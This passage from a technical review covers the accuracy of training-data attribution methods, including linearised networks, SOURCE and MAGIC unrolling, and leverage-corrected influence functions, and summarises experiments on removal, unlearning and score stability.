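$$\Big(\lambda I+\frac1{n_r}B_rK_{rr}\Big)\Delta\alpha_r=-\Big(\frac1{n_r}-\frac1n\Big)g_r-\frac1{n_r}B_rK_{rf}\Delta\alpha_f.$$

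Sun and Valaee multiply both sides by the kernel matrix and solve the resulting equivalent system. Since $B_r$ includes only the remaining examples, the result is a Newton step rather than the ordinary influence estimate. For squared error, the slopes are linear in the outputs, so the answer is exact.

One of their networks has about 2.9 million parameters, and they trained it on 2,000 MNIST images with ten outputs each. The system has one unknown for each output of each remaining image, so it has fewer than 20,000 unknowns. Removing 90% of the images leaves only 2,000 unknowns, so larger removals take less computation. But the kernel matrix has a row and a column for each output of each image, so its size grows with the square of the number of images. For all 60,000 MNIST training images, it would take about 1.4 terabytes in single precision.

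### What the penalty costs

Sun and Valaee first removed between 10% and 90% of the data from two linearised networks. The dual method was generally faster than the original formula, and both came close to the retrained parameters. The convolutional network used squared error, for which a Newton step is exact, so the agreement there mainly confirms the algebra and the solver. The fully connected network provides stronger evidence because it used cross-entropy, for which the step could have been inaccurate.

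The dual formula needs only kernel values, so it also works for infinitely wide networks whose kernel has a known formula. Sun and Valaee removed half the training data from two such networks, and the estimated changes in output and loss on ten test images closely matched the actual changes.

The ordinary network had two hidden layers of 2,048 units and was trained on 10,000 MNIST images of the digits 3 and 8. A larger $\lambda$ kept the network closer to its linearisation throughout training and brought both the original and the dual estimates closer to the results of retraining, but test accuracy fell steadily as $\lambda$ increased. With a small $\lambda$, the parameters moved too far and both estimates became unreliable.

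As with damping, part of the better agreement may be automatic, because a strong penalty keeps the parameters from changing much. The loss of accuracy is more informative, because a network can easily separate these two digits.

### Fine-tuning only the linear part

Starting from a pretrained network reduces this drawback, because the features in $J(x)$ are already useful. In *LQF* (linear quadratic fine-tuning), Achille, Golatkar and colleagues (2020) linearised a ResNet-50 at weights pretrained on ImageNet and trained the linearised model with squared error.

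Linearising a standard network had worked little better than retraining its last layer, so "LQF: Linear Quadratic Fine-Tuning" makes three changes. It replaces cross-entropy because the linearised outputs could grow large enough to make training unstable. It replaces ReLU activations because a unit with zero gradient at the start can never learn in a linearised network. It also uses K-FAC to rescale the training steps, because the curvature stays fixed and differs greatly between directions.

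In *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal*, Liu, Golatkar and Soatto (2023) did the same for a vision transformer, linearising its last seven attention blocks. The table gives test error in per cent for both models, with tasks ordered from most to least similar to ImageNet.

| Dataset | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, linearised | Transformer, ordinary | Transformer, linearised |
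|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 14.1 | 14.5 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Indoor scenes | 20.5 | 20.7 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Pets | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Dogs | 13.8 | 12.4 | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| Birds | 19.6 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Aircraft | 14.5 | 34.5 | 22.3 | 39.5 |
| Cars | 9.6 | 27.1 | 24.4 | 28.7 |

Linearising adds little error on tasks close to ImageNet, but it more than doubles the ResNet's error on aircraft. The transformer's advantage on dogs is misleading, because ordinary fine-tuning of only the last block lowers the error from 15.2% to 8.8%.

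With squared error, the effect of removing an example has an exact formula, but Achille and colleagues approximate the inverse matrix in it with K-FAC. They tested the resulting estimates by deleting training images, and accuracy fell faster when they deleted the images with the largest estimated effects. They did not compare individual estimates with leave-one-out retraining.

Removing data is a more direct use. *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2020) divides a model's weights into two sets. The core weights are trained in the ordinary way on data that nobody will ask to remove. The user weights, which enter the model linearly, are trained on the rest. To remove some of the user data, the method takes a Newton step on the user weights and adds a little noise to hide any remaining error.

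After ten requests that together removed 10% of the data, the model was indistinguishable from a retrained one on several tests, including one of how quickly it relearned the deleted images. Each request took two or three passes over the data, compared with 50 for retraining. A stronger penalty improved removal but lowered accuracy, the same trade-off that Sun and Valaee found. Adding 30% of the aircraft images to the core data improved both, because it moved the point of linearisation closer to the task.

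Liu and colleagues avoid the Newton step by dividing the data into shards and training a separate linearised model on each. Averaging the models' weights gives the same outputs as averaging their predictions, so subtracting one model's contribution removes its shard exactly. With 50 shards, they could drop half of them and lose only 4 percentage points of accuracy. However, dividing the data lowers accuracy even before any shard is removed. For aircraft, with only the last block linearised, accuracy fell from 62.2% with undivided training to 47.7% with 50 shards. The removal is exact for this sharded procedure, but the result is not an estimate of what an ordinary network would have learned without the data.

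### What a fixed kernel misses

Ordinary networks can change their features to suit the task. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* tests this by training networks to classify two inputs as the same or different. Networks that learn features develop pairs of weights that compare the two inputs directly. Lazy networks, whose features barely change during training, cannot do this, so they rely on statistical differences between "same" and "different" examples and need far more training data.

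*How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) describes feature learning as a change in the kernel, which comes to depend on the data and aligns better with the target. A fixed kernel works well only if it suits the task from the start. According to a hypothesis in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), this limits reinforcement learning on language models with automatically checkable rewards. If such training is lazy, the model should generalise poorly when the initial kernel does not match the new task. An accurate influence estimate for a lazy network may therefore reveal little about how a network that learns features uses its data.

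Transformers may be especially hard to keep in the lazy regime. In *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) study a simplified form of attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. "Linearized" here means they replace the exponential in attention with a simple approximation, not that the network is linear in its parameters.

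Minoza and colleagues pass the whole training set through this operation and train a two-layer network on the result. The operation cubes the matrix of similarities between training inputs, which also cubes the ratio of its largest to its smallest non-zero eigenvalue. From this, they derive that the network must be more than $10^{24}$ units wide for MNIST and $10^{29}$ for CIFAR-10.

The title is stronger than this argument supports. The derivation uses an upper bound on how far the kernel can drift, so it shows that a certain width is enough but not that a smaller one fails. Such bounds can be extremely pessimistic. For 5,000 images, Zhang and Zhang's theorem requires more than $10^{20}$ units, ignoring constants, yet their estimates were accurate with 10,000 units.

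Minoza and colleagues measured the distance between networks and their infinite-width predictions on CIFAR-10. As the width rose from 16 to 4,096, this distance grew from 3.7 to 12.6 for the attention network and fell from 246.2 to 56.9 for a plain ReLU network. The attention network was moving away from its limit, as they argue, but it was still closer to its limit than the ReLU network was at every width in their table.

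Minoza and colleagues also altered images slightly and counted how many of the most influential ones switched between helpful and harmful. With ten MNIST classes, 28.9% switched for the attention network and 3.3% for the ReLU network. With only cars and planes from CIFAR-10, the rates were similar, at 14.0% and 15.5%. The scores came from a kernel formula rather than retraining, so the experiment measures their sensitivity, not their accuracy. The paper concludes that EK-FAC and TRAK lack a foundation for transformers, but both methods linearise around the trained parameters and do not require the network to stay near its initial ones.

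### A good tangent can still miss interactions

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, measured the accuracy of a linearisation when used to estimate how much each training task contributes. They linearised a model once around its starting parameters, then predicted the result of training on any subset of tasks by fitting a small regression to compressed gradients.

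The average error in the linearised outputs was 1.02% on CIFAR-10, 2.40% on modular arithmetic, 0.51% for examples in a language model's prompt and 0.43% in reinforcement learning. These percentages are relative to the output, so if leaving out a task changes an output by only 5%, a 1% error is a fifth of that change.

Even when the outputs are accurate, the effects of tasks may not be additive. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared a linear surrogate, which gives each task a fixed score, with a kernel surrogate, which predicts the result for a subset of tasks from the results for similar subsets. This kernel compares sets of tasks and is not the NTK. The table gives the LDS.

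| Setting | Influence function | Linear surrogate | Kernel surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Modular quadratic | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment prompts | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Coin-flip prompts | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Robot tasks | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The kernel surrogate did best throughout, though its lead on robot tasks was no larger than the variation between runs. Its advantage over the linear surrogate suggests that interactions matter, but most scores are still far from 1.

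When Zhang and colleagues trained a small transformer on the quadratic task with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) kept rising and the linear surrogate's LDS eventually fell to 0.01. Two training methods that favour flatter minima limited the trace and kept the LDS roughly stable. The choice of training method can therefore make additive attribution more accurate without holding the parameters near their starting point, although this evidence comes from one small arithmetic problem.

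## Differentiating through the whole training run

Keeping a network close to its linearisation makes influence estimates more accurate but limits what the network can learn. Unrolling linearises the training run instead, without changing the network. It replaces each training step with a linear approximation at the parameters the run reached, then combines these approximations in sequence to estimate how a small change in one example's weight would have altered the final model.

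### One step at a time

Suppose training uses gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, and example $z$ has extra weight $\varepsilon$. Each step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\big[\nabla R(\theta_t)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\big].$$

Let $d_t$ be the derivative of $\theta_t$ with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$. The initial parameters do not depend on the data, so $d_0=0$. Differentiating both sides of the update gives

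$$d_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,d_t-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian at $\theta_t$. The first term passes on the change from earlier steps, and the second adds the direct effect of the reweighted example on this step. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step keeps 80% of the earlier change in a direction with curvature 2, and enlarges it by 10% in a direction with curvature $-1$. If training uses batches of $B$ examples, $H_t$ is the Hessian for the current batch, and the second term appears only when the batch contains $z$, multiplied by $n/B$.

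Unrolling does not require a convex loss, because it never inverts the Hessian. Where the curvature is zero or negative, a step simply preserves or enlarges the earlier change. The run does not have to converge either. The influence formula assumes that the final gradient is zero, whereas unrolling differentiates the final parameters wherever training stopped. Multiple minima do not make the definition ambiguous, since a run with a fixed starting point and batch order ends at only one set of parameters.

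On the W-shaped loss, twelve steps from $t=0.1$ with a learning rate of 0.1 take the parameter to 0.302, where the curvature is still negative. If removing some data adds a tilt $ct$ to the loss, the ordinary influence formula predicts a shift of $+1.38c$, which has the wrong sign. Unrolling predicts $-1.97c$. For $c=0.01$ that is $-0.0197$, and repeating the twelve steps with the tilt gives a shift of $-0.0198$.

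If the run continues, the derivative reaches $-3.9$ after 22 steps and then shrinks as the parameter enters the valley. At the minimum, each step multiplies the derivative by 0.8 and adds $-0.1$, so it settles at $-0.1/0.2=-0.5$, which is the ordinary influence estimate. The two methods therefore agree once a run has converged to a minimum with positive curvature.

TracIn, a popular method that needs no Hessian, sums the inner products of training and test gradients at several checkpoints. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) shows that TracIn's derivation leaves out the effect of earlier changes on later steps, which amounts to replacing every factor $I-\eta H_t$ with $I$. In the example, TracIn would give a shift of $-1.2c$ after 12 steps and $-10c$ after 100, by which point the correct derivative has settled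 at $-0.5c$.

### SOURCE: averaging the curvature over segments

Exact unrolling needs the parameters from every training step. When Bae and colleagues introduced SOURCE in 2024, the largest model they knew of that anyone had unrolled exactly had 300,000 parameters. SOURCE needs only a few saved checkpoints. It cuts the training run into segments and treats the average Hessian $\bar H$ and the example's average gradient $\bar g$ as constant within each one. Over a segment of $K$ steps, the changes from earlier segments are then multiplied by roughly $e^{-\eta K\bar H}$, and the segment itself adds

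$$-\big(I-e^{-\eta K\bar H}\big)\bar H^{-1}\bar g.$$

In a direction with curvature $h$, this is the influence formula with $1/h$ replaced by $(1-e^{-\eta Kh})/h$. The table compares these multipliers for $\eta=0.1$ and $K=100$, and includes damping of $1/(\eta K)=0.1$.

| Curvature $h$ | No damping, $1/h$ | SOURCE segment | Damped, $1/(h+0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
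| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

The last two columns are similar, so damping can be interpreted as more than a pull towards the trained parameters. A training run of limited length moves the parameters only a short way in flat directions, and damping of about $1/(\eta K)$ has a similar effect. Bae and colleagues therefore describe the damped influence function as approximately SOURCE with a single segment.

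Dividing training into several segments makes it possible to attribute a model to an early stage of its training. Suppose a second stage has $\eta K=10$. Almost none of the first stage's effect survives in a direction with curvature 1 ($e^{-10}\approx 0.00005$), but about 90% survives where the curvature is 0.01. An influence function computed on the combined data cannot represent this forgetting.

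In practice, SOURCE approximates $\bar H$ with EK-FAC, which has no negative eigenvalues. This avoids numerical trouble, but it prevents any segment from enlarging an earlier change, whereas the first steps in the W-shaped example did enlarge one. With $C$ checkpoints, SOURCE takes $C$ times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments, which takes six times as much. A variant that averages the parameters within each segment reduces this to three times.

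With one trained model, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TRAK, TracIn and EK-FAC influence functions on tasks from regression to language modelling. With ten models, it was best on every task except CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9. Its advantage was clearest in settings where influence functions should struggle. On networks trained for only three passes over partly corrupted data, influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. SOURCE also did best when Bae and colleagues trained networks on two datasets in turn and attributed the final model's behaviour to examples in the first dataset. But TRAK and influence functions had to treat the two stages as one dataset, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of using the training order.

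### MAGIC: replaying training backwards

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the derivative exactly. The recursion above runs forwards and needs a separate vector $d_t$ for every training example. Running it backwards needs one vector per test example and gives the influence of all the training examples together:

1. Start with the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters.
2. Go back one training step and load its parameters and batch.
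3. Take the inner product of the current vector with the gradient of each example in the batch. Multiplied by the learning rate and the example's scaling, with a minus sign, this is the step's contribution to the example's score.
4. Multiply the vector by $I-\eta H_t$, and repeat from the second step until the start of training.
5. Add up each example's contributions.

Differentiating through the whole training run gives the metagradient, the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to the data weights. For an optimiser such as Adam, which keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, the backward pass must also differentiate through those averages.

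Storing the state of every step is rarely practical. For an 86-million-parameter model trained with Adam for 30,518 steps, the parameters and running averages would take about 31 terabytes in single precision. MAGIC therefore uses REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), which stores a few states and recomputes the others as needed. For $T$ training steps, REPLAY's memory use grows with $\log T$, and it computes about $T+T\log T$ steps. In practice, each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. As of 2025, the backward pass also couldn't use specialised software such as FlashAttention, which speeds up ordinary training, because no equivalent existed for the second derivatives it needs.

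For a single CIFAR-10 test image, TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC. But MAGIC needs a new backward pass for each image, so a thousand images would take the equivalent of 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

MAGIC reached a rank correlation of 0.96 on random 1% removals from CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for the best existing method. On Gemma-2B, it reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. The Gemma experiment covered only fine-tuning, which trained a small set of added parameters on about 300,000 instruction examples. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the right size without rescaling. MAGIC uses the same kind of linear prediction as earlier methods and differs only in getting the derivative right, so their poor scores on these tasks came largely from errors in estimating the derivative.

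### Larger removals

MAGIC's accuracy falls as removals grow towards 20% of the data, because its derivative gives the slope only at the full dataset. Ilyas and Engstrom describe MAGIC as in some sense optimal among linear predictors, but this applies only to small removals. For larger removals, another line may predict better than the tangent. In the four-number example, the tangent to the response function has slope 3, but a line with slope 4 predicts the removal of the 6 exactly.

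How quickly accuracy falls depends on the training run. Chen and colleagues measured MAGIC's LDS in two settings, retraining 300 models for each size of removal:

| Model | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2-style model fine-tuned on short stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The fine-tuning run had only 256 steps and a very low learning rate, whereas the ResNet trained for 2,000 steps from random parameters. The language model's parameters probably moved little during fine-tuning, and the response probably stayed almost linear. The language-model result is therefore weak evidence about how well MAGIC would work on a full pretraining run.

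### Many predictions from a few replays

Chen and colleagues also reduce the computation needed for many test examples. The backward pass is linear in its starting vector, so starting from a weighted sum of test gradients gives the same weighted sum of the corresponding influence scores. They replay training for a few such combinations, then estimate each test example's scores by projecting them onto the space that the measured combinations span. This projection takes one additional forward pass through the derivatives of training per combination.

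They propose two ways of choosing the combinations. MAGE is designed to recover all the scores with the smallest total squared error. SPELL weights every test example equally and is designed to achieve a high LDS. The table shows SPELL's LDS on 500 test examples with 1% of the data removed.

| Replays | ResNet-9 | GPT-2-style model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

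SPELL beat random combinations, which scored 0.25 and 0.32 with 50 replays. But with a fifth of MAGIC's replays, SPELL is only about half as accurate, so someone who cares about 50 particular predictions would do better to run an exact replay for each one.

MAGE's results show that total error can be misleading. With 100 replays on the ResNet, its relative error was 0.16, but its LDS was 0.34, below SPELL's 0.45. On a set of 1,000 test images, the overall size of the scores varied by more than eight orders of magnitude between images, and the quarter of images with the largest scores accounted for 99.2% of the total squared size. A method can therefore reconstruct the table of scores with very little total error while estimating the scores for most images poorly.

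### Why an exact derivative can predict badly

Even an exact derivative poorly predicts the effect of removing training data unless training is smooth, a condition Ilyas and Engstrom's method requires. They call training smooth if small changes in the data weights change the derivative only slightly, so doubling a small change in weight roughly doubles its effect.

In the W-shaped example, when a run starts at 0.1 and continues to convergence, the exact derivative of its endpoint with respect to the tilt is $-0.5$. With a tilt of 0.09, the predicted shift is $-0.045$ and the true shift is $-0.048$. A tilt of 0.1 sends the run to the other valley, so the true shift is $-2.05$, but the predicted shift is only $-0.05$. Calculating the derivative more precisely would not reduce this error, because the derivative is already correct.

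Standard Adam is not smooth, because it divides by the square root of $v$, a running average of the squared gradient. The derivative of $\sqrt v$ is $1/(2\sqrt v)$, which is 500,000 when $v=10^{-12}$. Adding $10^{-6}$ inside the square root limits the derivative to 500. Ilyas and Engstrom make a similar change for their language models. Another remedy is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the influence of data seen during those steps. Both remedies change the training procedure to suit the estimate, as penalising distance from the initial parameters does, but they appear to restrict the network much less.

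### How two runs drift apart

Schioppa and colleagues study how far a small change in the data can push a run from its original path. They prove that the distance between the two sets of parameters after $T$ steps is at most

$$C\varepsilon S\big(1+e^{2AS}\big),\qquad S=\sum_{t<T}\eta_t,$$

where $S$ is the sum of the learning rates, $C$ limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and $A$ limits how quickly the loss and its gradient can change. An upper bound alone does not show that runs really diverge this fast, so they measured it. They took partly trained models, gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training with the same batches in the same order. For both BERT, a language model, and a ResNet, the distance grew roughly exponentially in $S$, quickly at first and then more slowly. The fitted rates in BERT's slower phase were between 30 and 130, so the distance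 doubled whenever $S$ rose by somewhere between 0.005 and 0.023.

A linear prediction can still be right when the effect grows exponentially, because the derivative can grow at the same rate. For any fixed number of steps, the effect is proportional to the change in weight if that change is small enough. But the largest change for which this holds may shrink as training continues, while the weight of a removed example stays the same. In BERT, the fitted growth rate also depended on the amount of extra weight. If the response had been linear, the extra weight would have changed the distance but not its growth rate.

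They then tested whether influence scores become less predictive as training continues. They reduced the weight of one training example at a time, continued training, and compared the changes in test loss with scores computed at the starting checkpoint. For BERT, the correlation was high for a few steps, then quickly fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily.

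Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict only a limited number of fine-tuning steps and that testing them against full retraining is a mistake. The later MAGIC results show that this conclusion is too general. The scores in the fading experiment came from gradients or a Hessian at one checkpoint, without unrolling the steps that followed, so they would have gone out of date even if the response had stayed linear. MAGIC unrolls those steps and accurately predicted the results of an entire ResNet-9 training run. Divergence limits the method when training is not smooth enough.

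### When the derivative explodes

*MathaMAGICal* gives an example of such a failure. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic, then used MAGIC to score blocks of 512 tokens. As the backward pass moved through the training of an 86-million-parameter model, the running derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Growth of 0.5% is harmless over a short period:

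$$1.005^{100}\approx1.6,\qquad\text{but}\qquad1.005^{30{,}518}\approx10^{66}.$$

Single-precision numbers go up to about $3\times10^{38}$. A value that starts at 1 and grows by 0.5% per step would pass this limit after about 17,800 steps, so the scores for data in the first 42% of training would be unusable. Lee and colleagues found that 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

Higher numerical precision would not have fixed this. The largest finite score was $5.5\times10^{30}$, which predicts that removing one block would change the test loss by that amount. The true change must be far smaller. In such a run, the tangent is useful only for changes to a block's weight that are much smaller than removing the block entirely.

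Clipping the running derivative made every score finite, but the LDS values were low (0.17 and 0.22, as mentioned earlier). Clipping also changes the relative sizes of contributions from different steps, so the result is no longer the exact derivative. Each LDS used only 12 retrained subsets, which is too few to rule out a modest correlation, but both values are far below what MAGIC achieved elsewhere. More smoothing inside Adam's square root didn't solve the problem either. Values of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$ stopped the model from learning arithmetic at all, and no tested value gave both a capable model and stable scores for the whole run.

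### Short windows

Lee and colleagues therefore started from checkpoints at four stages in the training of a 152-million-parameter model, trained for another 100 steps from each, and attributed only those steps. The test set had 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training. For each 100-step window, they removed random 1% subsets of the blocks and retrained 48 times from the same checkpoint.

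| Stage | Problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Skill appearing | 17 | 0.86 |
| Skill forming | 89 | 0.99 |
| Skill present | 174 | 0.99 |

Lee and colleagues computed inner products of gradients at the starting checkpoint for two training windows at 152 million parameters. These inner products don't account for anything that happens during the window, and their LDS was only 0.21 and 0.13. Unrolling is therefore worthwhile even over 100 steps.

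The usable window length depends on the training set-up. For the smaller model with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and $-0.08$ over 400. This drop must have happened because the response to a 1% removal stopped being close to linear, not because of overflow, since growth of 0.5% per step amounts to a factor of only about 7 after 400 steps. Smaller batches also seemed to make the scores less accurate, but the number of steps usually changed with the batch size, so the experiments do not separate the two effects.

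Even accurate scores describe only the run they come from. Lee and colleagues compared windows with identical blocks but a different batch size, optimiser or amount of smoothing. The rank correlations between their scores ranged from $-0.01$ to 0.09, and those between different seeds ranged from 0.00 to 0.08. MAGIC's single-model setting allows for this, but it matters to anyone choosing data for a new model. If the true correlation between seeds is 0.04, the noise in each run's scores has about 24 times the variance of the signal they share. By the earlier formula for ensembles, averaging 24 runs would bring the correlation with the typical effect to only about 70% of its limit.

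Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked examples and isolated arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. After eight passes of training without any worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the same number of random blocks was removed. Removing the arithmetic facts left it able to solve 126. Verbal descriptions and code traces mattered less. Ranking the four types by how much their removal hurt performance gave the same order as ranking them by their share of the most helpful blocks, though two rankings of four items would match by chance one time in 24. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so their importance may partly reflect formatting.

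### The optimiser and the learning rate

Several unrolling methods assume ordinary gradient descent, although most large models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mismatch in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. They derived an unrolling formula for AdamW, then tested both it and the formula for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on models trained with AdamW. They obtained the ground truth by leaving an example out of a single training step and then continuing the run as before. The table gives rank correlations for the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

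| Model | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

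Using the right optimiser helped in every case, but the learning rate often mattered more. A higher rate makes each step longer, so a linear approximation of the step is less accurate. These errors accumulate over the remaining steps, and the estimates were indeed best for examples removed near the end of training. Deng and colleagues attribute nearly all the error left after correcting the optimiser to this linearisation, but their method builds on one that also replaces each step's Hessian with an average of gradient products, which may cause some of that error. A very low learning rate may also leave a model undertrained, so the best correlations in the table may not come from useful models.

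Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the linearisation error that needs no retraining. On the two MNIST networks, its rank correlation with the true error in the parameters was between 0.83 and 0.89. The estimate could help identify which scores to distrust, but they have not tested it on language models or on MAGIC.

The same trade-off appears when attribution guides the choice of data during training. Deng and colleagues scored each candidate example by its estimated effect on the validation loss $K$ steps later and trained on the best ones. A larger $K$ captures more of an example's effects but adds linearisation error. On MNIST, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

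## Correcting the estimate when many or high-leverage examples are removed

Even an exact derivative of the training run gives each example one fixed score, and the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' scores. This sum is inaccurate when the removed examples helped to constrain the parameters, because the remaining data constrain them less and the parameters move further than predicted.

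In the four-number example, the 3 has no influence on the mean because it equals the mean. The influence function therefore predicts the same change, $-0.75$, whether we remove the 6 alone or both the 3 and the 6. The true changes are $-1$ and $-1.5$. Removing the 3 as well moves the mean further because the 3 supplies a quarter of the curvature.

### The Newton step and leverage

A Newton step uses the curvature of the loss after the removal. Let $T$ be the set of removed examples, with gradients $g_i$ and Hessians $H_i$ at the trained parameters. The gradient of the full training loss is zero there, so the remaining examples contribute a gradient of $-\frac1n\sum_{i\in T}g_i$. Fitting a parabola to their loss and moving to its lowest point gives

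$$\Delta\theta_{\text{Newton}}=\frac1n\Big(H-\frac1n\sum_{i\in T}H_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in T}g_i.$$

The influence formula uses only the full-data curvature $H$, while the Newton step subtracts the removed examples' curvature from it. If the loss is quadratic, the Newton step is exact. Removing the 3 and the 6 halves the curvature, so the Newton step doubles the estimate from $-0.75$ to $-1.5$.

The drawback is that every group needs a new inverse. For single examples there is a shortcut if the model has one output that is linear in its parameters, as in logistic regression. Then $H_i=b_ix_ix_i^\top$, where $x_i$ lists the example's features and $b_i$ is the curvature of its loss with respect to the output. Multiplying out gives

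$$\Big(H-\frac{b_i}{n}x_ix_i^\top\Big)H^{-1}x_i=(1-h_i)\,x_i,\qquad h_i=\frac{b_i}{n}\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i.$$

$h_i$ is the example's leverage, the share of the curvature it supplies in the directions that affect its prediction. Since $g_i$ is a multiple of $x_i$, the Newton step for removing one example is its influence estimate divided by $1-h_i$.

Without a penalty on the parameters, the leverages sum to the number of parameters $d$, so their average over $n$ examples is $d/n$. The correction is about 1% with 100 examples per parameter, but with only two, the average leverage is 0.5 and the influence function typically captures only about half of an example's effect. A penalty lowers the leverages.

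### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct each example for its own leverage and then add up the results:

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{rescaled}}=\frac1n\sum_{i\in T}\frac{H^{-1}g_i}{1-h_i}.$$

This correction needs no new inverse for logistic regression. The scores also remain additive, so picking the highest-scoring examples still finds the group with the largest predicted effect. The table shows the estimated changes in the mean.

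| Removed | Influence function | Rescaled | Newton step | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.75 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.75 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Rescaling is exact for the 6 alone. It does not help with the pair, because the 3 still has a score of zero.

The shortfall is much larger when the removed examples are duplicates. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang et al., 2019) shows that when a group consists of $k$ copies of one example, the Newton step equals the influence estimate divided by $1-kh_i$. For ten copies with a leverage of 0.09 each, the Newton step is therefore ten times the influence estimate. Rescaling each copy's estimate by its own leverage would increase the total by only about 10%, because each copy has low leverage while the other nine remain in the training set.

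### Tests on logistic regression

Koh and colleagues removed 1,700 groups of training examples from each of five datasets, with each group containing up to a quarter of the data. They chose mostly hard cases, such as groups of examples with similar features or gradients. The influence estimates were often much too small, but their Spearman correlation with the results of retraining was between 0.89 and 0.99. The Newton step was usually close to the true effect, so most of the error came from ignoring how removing a group changes the curvature.

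They could not fully explain the high correlations. On synthetic data, they constructed groups for which the influence function and the Newton step had opposite signs. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that in most real datasets the factors $1/(1-h_i)$ are similar across examples. The influence function then underestimates every group's effect by a similar proportion, which hardly affects how the groups rank.

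In their own experiments, they fitted logistic regressions to five datasets of images, sounds and emails, and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. The rescaled estimates were close to the results of retraining in nearly every case, and about as good as the Newton step. On photographs of cats and dogs, the rescaled estimates remained accurate, but the influence function ranked the groups wrongly because the size of its error depended on how they had chosen the group.

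Two further experiments varied the leverage. When Rubinstein and Hopkins shrank a set of film reviews until it had few examples per parameter, the influence function became much less accurate, but the rescaled version's accuracy changed little. On images of dogs and fish, with 2,048 features and 1,800 examples, the influence function was accurate only with a strong penalty.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training data and estimated the effect of removing it. Such an unusual example can have high leverage, and the influence function underestimated its effect. Someone using influence functions to screen for poisoned data could therefore miss it, though they do not expect rescaling to be a secure defence either.

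Most of the features in these experiments came from neural networks, but the networks stayed fixed and only the logistic regression was retrained, so the results apply to retraining a last layer. With the Gauss–Newton matrix, the same algebra extends to a whole network, where dividing by $1-h_i$ becomes inverting a small matrix with one row per output. There is less evidence that the correction helps in that case. It left TRAK's LDS unchanged. Choi and colleagues improved the predicted sizes with a similar correction for whole groups, but their ground truth was the PBRF rather than retraining.

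### Error bounds with local conditions

Earlier bounds on the Newton step's error assumed a minimum amount of curvature at every setting of the parameters. Logistic regression without a penalty violates this assumption because its curvature approaches zero as the parameters grow and the predictions become certain. Adding a penalty of strength $\lambda$ satisfies the assumption, but the bounds then scale as $1/\lambda^3$. With the weak penalties used in practice, they are too loose to explain why the Newton step is more accurate than the influence function.

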